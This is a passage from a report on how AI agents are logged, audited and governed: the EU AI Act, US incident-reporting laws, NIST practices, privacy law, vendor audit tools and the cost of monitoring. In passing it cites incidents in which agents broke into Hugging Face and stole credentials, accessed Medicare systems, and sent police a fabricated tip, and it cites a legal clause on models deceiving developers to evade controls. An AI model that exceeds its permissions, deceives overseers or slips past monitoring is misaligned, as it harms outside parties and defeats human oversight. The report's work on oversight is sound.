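Article 12 states what the log is for, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields the log must contain. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a list of minimum contents: the start and end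 of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify whether a hiring agent's log must include tool arguments or approvals.

A technical standard could fill this gap. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the European Commission has cited the European version in the EU's Official Journal.

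Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events over its whole lifetime, but nobody has to store the logs that long. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, and it covers only logs under the company's control. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor holds the logs, the deployer may have none to keep, so its contract should guarantee access to them. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might find an agent's documentation years after its logs were deleted.

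The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took legal effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started that August. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. For systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

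### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The shop's refund agent falls under none of them, and neither do most agents that write code, summarise meetings or answer questions about parcels, so Article 12 doesn't require their deployers to log anything.

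Some agents in listed areas are also exempt. An agent isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Filing job applications by date might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so an agent that ranks applicants by predicted performance isn't exempt.

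A change of use can bring an agent under the rules. If a company buys an agent meant for general office work and uses it to screen applicants, Article 25 treats the company as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

The program that reads the logs can be high-risk even when the agent isn't. Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, a category that could cover a language model that rates engineers from their coding agents' transcripts.

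The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation that OpenAI had meant to isolate, so the high-risk logging rules would probably not have covered them.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A $360 overpayment does not meet this definition. The table compares the Act's deadlines with those in other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

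| Law | Who reports | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Whoever is responsible for the data, usually the deployer | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
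| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline matters most to the shop because it applies to any agent that handles personal data in the EU. If the agent sends one customer's order history to another customer, the shop may have to tell the data protection authority what kinds of data it disclosed and roughly how many people are affected. The shop can find both in time if it logs which data each call used.

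These periods start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred. None would have started on the day of the Medicare access, since OpenAI learned of it weeks later. Such deadlines encourage fast reporting but not fast detection, because a company that never reads its logs finds few incidents to report. Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data.

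Article 73 also restricts repairs. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to limit a payment tool immediately should therefore save the old version and its settings first.

### American laws for model developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report incidents such as a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. Developers must also report cases where a model deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially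 higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out much of what earlier sections described. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, so it would not count as loss of control. It might count under the deception clause, but only if the agents' conduct showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. An agent could break into another company, steal its credentials and cause millions of dollars in damage without clearly triggering a reporting requirement.

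Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, and a 2026 California law sets up a registry of AI auditors. Either could make a company's account of an incident more credible, but auditors can check it only against records the company has kept. None of these laws specifies what an ordinary deployer such as the shop must put in its agent's log.

Congress may add to these duties. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

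### The federal incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document uses the government's new official term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the document from a lawyer's perspective.

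The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Operators should keep tamper-resistant, timestamped logs that let them reconstruct agents' steps, tool calls and reasoning. After an incident, they should also preserve whatever model weights, checkpoints, environments, network logs and rejected tool calls the investigation needs. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigators, who relied on agents running one of the models under investigation, could not fully meet that last recommendation.

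"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker. If hidden text in the order data made the shop's agent pay $400, the payment would not be a control incident, but it might be one if the agent had exceeded its limit unprompted. Nobody can tell these cases apart before examining the log, so a deployer should preserve the same evidence for both.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices mainly address the organisations running the agents, although about half of some 30 recently disclosed incidents reached an outside party. This is only partly fair, because under the practices operators should notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, though there is little advice for those parties on their own logs. The piece also points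 out that the document's monitoring layers (model, harness, host and network) omit identity systems, which record how an agent used its accounts. The author sells security services, but this point fits the Hugging Face case, where shared credentials connected the two companies' records.

In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published separate guidance for deployers, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reports that the guidance lists "obscure event records" among the risks of using agents. NIST also plans further work, which could include updating its log-management guidance to cover AI-specific records and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

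None of this is binding. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some legal weight in lawsuits. But a court might hesitate to apply advice for frontier laboratories to a shop.

### Securities firms and their agents

US securities brokers already have to keep many records, whether a person or a program creates them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. An agent's email to a client about a trade would count. Firms that store these records electronically must either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, timestamped trail of every change and deletion.

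The rule doesn't mention agents' reasoning or tool calls. Other rules already cover the record created when a tool call places an order, but it is less clear whether a firm must keep reasoning that the agent never sent to anyone.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the user's intended authority and that multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The report adds no new rules, but a firm that can't explain an agent's trade would struggle to show that it had supervised the agent as existing rules require.

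### Data minimisation, access and deletion

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves these rules in force. The shop's agent isn't high-risk, so the shop can't rely on the AI Act's six-month minimum and has to justify its own retention period. Needing the logs to investigate wrong refunds, which customers usually report within three months, is a much better justification than the possibility that the logs might be useful one day.

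Customers can ask for a copy of their data, and the shop normally has a month to respond. The copy may have to include more than the conversation, because a reader's finding that a session is possible fraud is also information about the customer. The shop must also protect other people whose details appear in the same transcript.

Customers can also ask for deletion, but the shop can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to establish or defend a legal claim. The customer who received $400 can't make the shop erase the evidence that she owes it $360, but the shop would find it harder to justify keeping her conversation about an unrelated parcel.

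Using a language model from another company to read the logs can reduce mistakes that the agent and its reviewer share, but it also discloses customers' conversations to one more company. The shop needs a contract that limits what that company may do with the conversations.

### Limits on monitoring workers

A coding agent's log records what the agent did, but also what an employee asked it, when she worked and which mistakes she needed help with. A security auditor wants to find everything one user did, but a privacy lawyer will question why a manager should have the same access.

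In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had not adequately protected an employee whose employer had read his messages on a work account. The relevant questions included whether the employer had told him in advance about the monitoring and its extent, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The case predates AI agents, but the same questions apply when an employer reads employees' prompts. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

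The AI Act doesn't override such protections. It lets member states keep or adopt rules that favour workers, and it requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Rules outside the EU are often looser. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

An employer can reduce the conflict if it reports findings by agent and version, and lets investigators look up a named employee only when a specific finding calls for it. It should also say in advance whether it will use the logs to judge employees' performance, because employees who suspect that it will may move their work to tools the employer doesn't log.

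### Litigation holds and confidentiality

A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States has to preserve relevant records, even if its own policy would delete them. This duty is called a litigation hold, and courts can penalise a company that loses evidence it should have kept.

A court order can extend the duty to preserve records to a very large set of logs. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The order didn't cover customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to preserve new outputs ended that September. A deployer's privacy notice should therefore mention that legal proceedings can delay deletion, and its software needs a way to exempt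 only particular records from automatic deletion.

Logs can also contain trade secrets, passwords and legal advice. National Law Review notes that the October practices don't discuss legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. It recommends that counsel direct investigations where appropriate. Doing so may protect a lawyer's analysis of the $400 refund, but it generally doesn't make the underlying log privileged. The firm also advises companies to review their contracts for terms on notice, cooperation and confidentiality. Without such terms, the shop would have to negotiate during an incident whether it may show a vendor's transcript to an affected customer's bank.

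### Keeping evidence while storing less

The shop can protect privacy without deleting everything early, but each method makes some investigations harder.

| Method | Privacy benefit | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, addresses and card numbers never enter the main log | The software may remove a detail that mattered |
| Separate keys | A thief who copies the log can't read it | Searching many sessions is slow; text is lost once its key is gone |
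| Tiered retention | Full text exists for a short time | The cause of a problem found late may be unrecoverable |
| Restricted access | Fewer people see private conversations | Approval takes time |

Redaction works best if the software replaces each person's name with a consistent code. An investigator can then see that the agent sent customer c-2088's order to customer c-3141, which she couldn't see if every name became "[NAME]". Using codes reduces the privacy risk, but the log still contains personal data under the GDPR as long as the shop can match codes to people, so the shop still has duties under that law. Redaction can also remove instructions that an attacker hid in an address field.

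The shop encrypts the text of each session with a separate key and stores the keys in another system, which another team controls. This also helps with deletion. Erasing an event from a hash chain would make the log look tampered with, but if the chain covers the encrypted text, the shop can leave the chain intact and destroy the key, which must include any backup copies. Unencrypted fields, such as times and customer codes, will remain. The shop should check with a lawyer that destroying the key counts as erasure.

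Retention periods should reflect how long problems take to surface. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that 84 days passed before OpenAI notified Australia, and that roughly four months passed before Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model. Ninety days of logs would have covered the first two periods, and six months would have covered all three. Even six months may be too short, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

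The shop might choose this invented schedule:

| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Full text of every session, encrypted | 90 days |
| Full text of flagged sessions and a random 1% of the rest | One year |
| Times, tools, amounts, approvals and customer codes | Two years |
| Monthly counts that identify nobody | Indefinitely |

At 12,400 sessions a month, the shop would hold the full text of about 37,000 recent sessions, compared with about 149,000 if it kept everything for a year. The random sample lets the shop search for kinds of failure it learns about later. A year's sample contains about 1,500 sessions, so a failure that affects one session in 1,000 has about a 77% chance of appearing at least once. The sample is almost useless for investigating a particular customer's complaint.

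Suppose no reader had flagged session s-7731 and a bookkeeper noticed the payment in February 2027. The remaining fields would show an approval for $40 and a payment of $400, which is enough for the shop to ask for the money back and justify a cap on the payment tool. But the order data would have been deleted in December, so the shop could no longer check whether hidden instructions had caused the error. The shop could keep the full text of all refund sessions for six months and delete parcel enquiries sooner, since a wrong answer about a parcel rarely needs an investigation.

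Restricting access preserves the most evidence, because the records stay complete. The shop can require a second person's approval and a written reason before anyone reads a full transcript, and log each access. In an emergency, an agent could keep paying out money during a two-hour wait for approval, so on-call staff should be able to open a transcript immediately and have their reasons reviewed the next day.

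## What companies log, review and disclose

The shop can choose its own retention schedule because it writes its own logs. A company that buys an audit product accepts the vendor's choices about what to record and how long to keep it, and those choices vary widely among vendors. The comparison below uses vendors' documentation from February to October 2026. Some products are still in beta, so details may change quickly.

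### Five audit products

GitLab hosts software projects, and its *Audit AI events* describes its log of agents' work on them. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* covers an interface that lets business customers retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. OpenAI offers a similar service for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. Fivetran (in *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*) and Enkrypt AI, whose software reads OpenAI's logs, give further details of what the logs contain. Microsoft collects audit records in its Purview portal and manages agents from several vendors in its Agent 365 product. PingOne manages the identities that people and software use to sign in, and Ping Identity's *AI agent logging and auditing* explains how to search PingOne's records of agents.

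| | GitLab (beta) | Claude Compliance API | OpenAI Compliance Platform | Microsoft Purview and Agent 365 | PingOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Agent sessions, with model, tools and project | Account activity, chats, Claude Code and Cowork sessions | Conversations, Codex, custom agents, sign-ins, administrators' changes | Interactions, files accessed, agent and model versions, administrators' changes | Agent created, updated or deleted |
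| Text of prompts and responses | Yes, except in some workflows | In chats and session transcripts, but not in the activity feed | Yes | Stored apart from the Copilot Studio audit record | No |
| Kept for | No period given | Activity: six years. Chats and files: customer's choice | 30 days | Copilot audit records: 180 days by default. Agent 365 data: 30 days | Two years |
| Export | Download or live stream | API | Append-only log files | Portal or API | Reports of up to 14 days |
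| Other vendors' agents | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | No | No | Yes, but some records cost extra | Agents registered in PingOne |
| Stated exclusions | Self-hosted gateways that nobody has configured | Text from agents built on the API; Claude Code run through other clouds; zero data retention | Applications built on the API | Some channels | None |

The Claude and OpenAI products mainly record how employees use the vendor's own applications, so they are much less useful for an agent that a company builds on a model provider's API. Anthropic's interface returns no prompts or responses for such agents, and Enkrypt AI writes that their traffic doesn't pass through OpenAI's compliance logs. If the shop had built its refund agent this way, neither product would show the $400 payment call, and the shop would need its own log.

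### Claims, defaults and gaps

GitLab advertises that it records every agent action in one audit trail, but its documentation lists several exceptions. GitLab doesn't store the events until a customer turns storage on, although it can stream them to another system in the meantime. Some automated workflows keep only metadata, such as the model and tool names. A customer that runs GitLab's AI gateway on its own servers gets no events in the dashboard until someone changes a setting.

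Agents from other vendors run on developers' own machines, and GitLab receives their sessions only after someone installs the connection. Sessions from Cursor and Codex then arrive every 30 minutes, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to stop a harmful action.

Anthropic's session transcripts are more detailed, but they show only what Claude received and returned. They don't show what happened on the user's device, so they would miss the deletions in the earlier clean-up example. They also leave out the model's reasoning and, by default, cut each tool input or text result to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,700 English words. An instruction hidden further down a long web page would be missing unless the investigator had asked for the longer version, which allows about a megabyte.

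Employees can also destroy evidence by deleting their Claude chats. The interface still shows that a deleted chat existed and when the user deleted it, but its text is gone. Anthropic advises customers to export anything they may need while it is still available. If an administrator switches the interface off, most recording stops, but the log still includes that change, so an auditor can at least see who caused the gap.

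Microsoft's records list each file or message that Copilot accessed, whether Copilot read or changed it, how sensitive it was, and whether Microsoft detected an attempt to plant instructions in it. Few of the schemas described earlier include these details, which an investigator could use to connect a poisoned document to the session that read it. The conversation text is harder to find. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit record contains an identifier for the transcript but not the text, which a separate Microsoft tool "attempts to retrieve".

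The documentation isn't entirely consistent about whether audit logs include the text of prompts and responses. In its guide to Agent 365, Microsoft writes that the audit log captures both. The differing descriptions may be accurate for different products or screens, but a customer can't safely assume that the log will include the text.

These sources include only one independent test of these products, and it is small. Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, blocked some agents and then searched the log for his changes. He found several, but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or its SharePoint agents, although he had blocked those too. Microsoft may have fixed this since February. A customer can do a similar test in an afternoon by running a session with known steps, exporting the log and checking which steps it includes.

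Retention is the easiest gap to overlook. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. Microsoft also deletes Agent 365's activity data after 30 days, but it keeps audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot for 180 days by default. If a bookkeeper noticed the 14 September payment in November, a 30-day log would no longer include it. PingOne keeps its records for two years, but its agent event types cover changes to an agent's registration, so they could help establish who created the refund agent but not what it paid.

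### Dashboards and built-in risk levels

GitLab's dashboard counts agents, sessions and tool calls over the past seven or 30 days and compares each count with the previous period. These figures can show that a team started using a new tool last week, but not whether any session went wrong.

Microsoft's dashboard lists the agents active in the past 30 days, starting with those at the highest risk level. It shows activities such as oversharing or moving data out of the company, and recommends remedies. The risk levels come from a system designed to detect employees who steal or leak data, and customers add an agent to its policies "as you would a user". Early research on intrusion detection found that comparisons with normal behaviour work less well for users without regular habits. Microsoft's guide gives no error rates for the risk levels.

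The recommendations also use Microsoft's own compliance products. These may be what a customer needs when an agent shares too many files, but the best fix for the refund agent was a limit in the payment tool, which is unlikely to appear among a data-protection product's recommendations.

Some of these remedies need monitoring too. When one of Microsoft's data-loss policies blocks a message from an agent, the agent isn't notified, so it may continue as if the message had arrived. Its transcript could then include an email that the customer never received. Microsoft tells the agent's owner to watch for such blocks, and an auditor should compare the transcript with the policy's log.

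### What surveys and indexes show about adoption

A product's features don't show how many customers turn them on or read the results. Several studies are relevant, but each covers a narrower question than how many deployers keep and review transcripts.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demos, had a second person check every entry, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Ten of the agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only warned users who had reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor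 individual sessions.

The Index also covers whether websites can recognise an agent, which affects what the owner of a target system can record. Seven of the 30 agents published a stable name and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. When an agent looks like a person using a browser, a bank's log may show a change to a customer's address without showing that an agent made it.

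These findings cover what developers offer and document. A deployer might add its own logging to an agent that has none, or buy an agent with full traces and never read them.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed systems, 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation, supplemented by methods such as language-model judges. Three quarters of the teams used expert feedback or comparisons between versions instead of formal benchmarks.

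The 74% is not the share of companies that review transcripts. One team interviewed had an agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. A clinician can check the finished request without looking at the steps that produced it, and would then miss the kind of corrupt success described earlier.

The sample also limits what the 74% figure can show, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and events for agent developers. They warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even with a random sample of 86, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points in either direction. The data are from April to November 2025, and agents have since become able to work for much longer without help.

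*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the developers it studied rarely watched action logs or reasoning traces while an agent worked, and the researchers suspect this was related to how the developers assigned tasks. The developers treated reviewing afterwards as separate work, and how much they did depended on the task. One developer said that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded confident. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, discussed earlier, experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. This is compatible with developers rarely watching logs, because someone can notice a wrong result and stop the agent without reading its log.

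Consultants' surveys report larger numbers, but they are weaker evidence. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature governance model for them. Deloitte sells advice on governance. The companies also judged their own maturity, so one with a committee and a written policy could call its model mature even if it stored no tool calls.

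### What AI developers publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report that they use models to review their internal agents' work and refer serious cases to people. Outsiders mostly have to judge such work from the documents companies choose to release.

One of these is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, its risks and the tests it passed or failed. Staufer and colleagues looked for cards that covered the whole agent, including its tools, memory and permissions, because a model can be safe in a chat window and still do damage with access to a browser. They found such cards for four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of their case studies counts only two, so the total depends on what qualifies.)

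Other safety information was also scarce:

| Information | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A published safety or trust framework | 15 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |

The researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. The gaps were largest for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. They found information on all eight topics for Claude Code, but on only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Companies with missing information may still have tested their agents and kept the results private or shared them only with customers. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents, so the Index may also contain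 uncorrected errors. It doesn't cover what companies have published in 2026.

For business agents, part of the gap comes from shared responsibility. HubSpot, for example, lets customers assemble agents from templates. It can't test every agent its customers might build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues note that platforms like this tend to publish security certifications instead of tests of the agents. A certification may show that a company protects its servers well, but it doesn't measure how often an agent breaks its instructions.

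System cards mostly describe tests, so they have limited value for judging deployed agents. A developer's risk report has a wider scope, but its conclusions depend on the developer's own judgement. An incident report uses real records, as OpenAI's and METR's did after the attack on Hugging Face, but it covers one event and can't show how many similar events went unnoticed. Anthropic's study of a million tool calls is closer to a public activity report, with a stated sample and percentages.

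### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Two commitments from September 2026 could give outsiders better access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

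An evaluator who already works inside a company could avoid some of the problems METR faced. She could see records before the company deletes them, and choose which transcripts to read instead of starting from the company's selection. A useful agreement would let her open any relevant transcript rather than only summaries, publish a critical finding without the company's consent, and keep her position after a disagreement.

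The auditor under the accord may instead audit internal controls. Such an audit can establish that a company has a logging policy and that someone signs off on serious alerts. If nobody reads a transcript, though, the audit would be weak evidence about what the agents did. The auditor could make it much stronger by drawing a random sample of sessions and following each one from the raw record to the company's decision about it.

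### The argument that monitoring isn't ready

Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building ways to monitor them. They report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, for example by editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Regulators increasingly assume that someone can watch these agents and step in, but Srikumar and Nguyen believe no mature system exists for doing this at the current scale of deployment.

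Their main example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that recording and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Even if the bank paid for it, the data would be spread among companies that don't share it. And when software flagged a possible violation, a person with the right expertise would still have to decide whether the agent had made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client.

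The argument about cost applies much more to reading logs than to storing them. Suppose the bank has 5,000 sessions a day and stores 30 megabytes for each, as in the earlier example of a wasteful format. After a year it would hold about 55 terabytes, which would cost about $1,100 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Having a language model read every action would cost about $260,000 a year, assuming 47,800 tokens per session, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, and a price of $3 per million tokens. Their tuned filter would reduce that to about $80,000.

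Srikumar and Nguyen give an example of such savings. Anthropic reduced the extra computation needed for its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. It now runs a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the first check flags. This is good evidence that checking everything can take little extra computation, but finding forbidden content is a different task from noticing that an agent skipped an identity check. Zhang and colleagues' filter did examine agents' actions, but its savings came with fewer detections.

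Besides closer monitoring of high-stakes agents, the two recommend logging only some reasoning steps and tool calls. This would save money but could miss expensive mistakes like the $400 refund, which was revealed by the arguments of a single tool call. They point out that network engineers learned to log, for example, one packet in every 1,000. That works well for measuring traffic, but a sample of one session in 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including that refund. A deployer can usually save more by storing all the tool calls and limiting how many a model or person reads, although the privacy rules discussed earlier may still require it to discard some of the text.

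Vendors are starting to address the problem of scattered data. IBM is developing a feature for Guardium, its data-security product, that combines records of Claude's activity with logs from tools and databases into a single timeline, matching them by details such as user, time, session and tool name. The bank would need this, but so far it is only IBM's description of a private preview. The feature also gets its Claude records from Anthropic's compliance interface, so it presumably has the same gaps, including the missing text from agents that a customer builds on the API. Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal for a shared trace format would help, and OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions are the obvious starting point.

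The shortage of reviewers is harder to dismiss. If software flags 1% of the bank's 5,000 daily sessions and each takes ten minutes to review, one person needs a full day to review them. At 5%, the bank needs five people. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents in 2025 took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which suggests that the problem was still manageable then. But agents took so few steps partly because companies had deliberately kept them simple. As agents take on longer tasks, fewer of their errors will come up while a person is already looking at the work.

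*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine learning of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other unreviewed sources. The review also found that tools largely automate the detection of problems, but investigating and responding to them still takes considerable human work. A bank choosing a tool today therefore has little independent evidence that it works, although the review doesn't show that the tools fail.

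Srikumar and Nguyen argue, against critics who would restrict agents instead of watching them, that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. This is partly right, though the prediction can be general. To justify a cap on the payment tool, the shop needed to predict only that an agent might someday pay too much. The bank can limit its agents' access to money and records in the same way. But no permission setting can stop an agent from judging two similar clients differently, so the bank would still have to compare the agents' decisions across many sessions.
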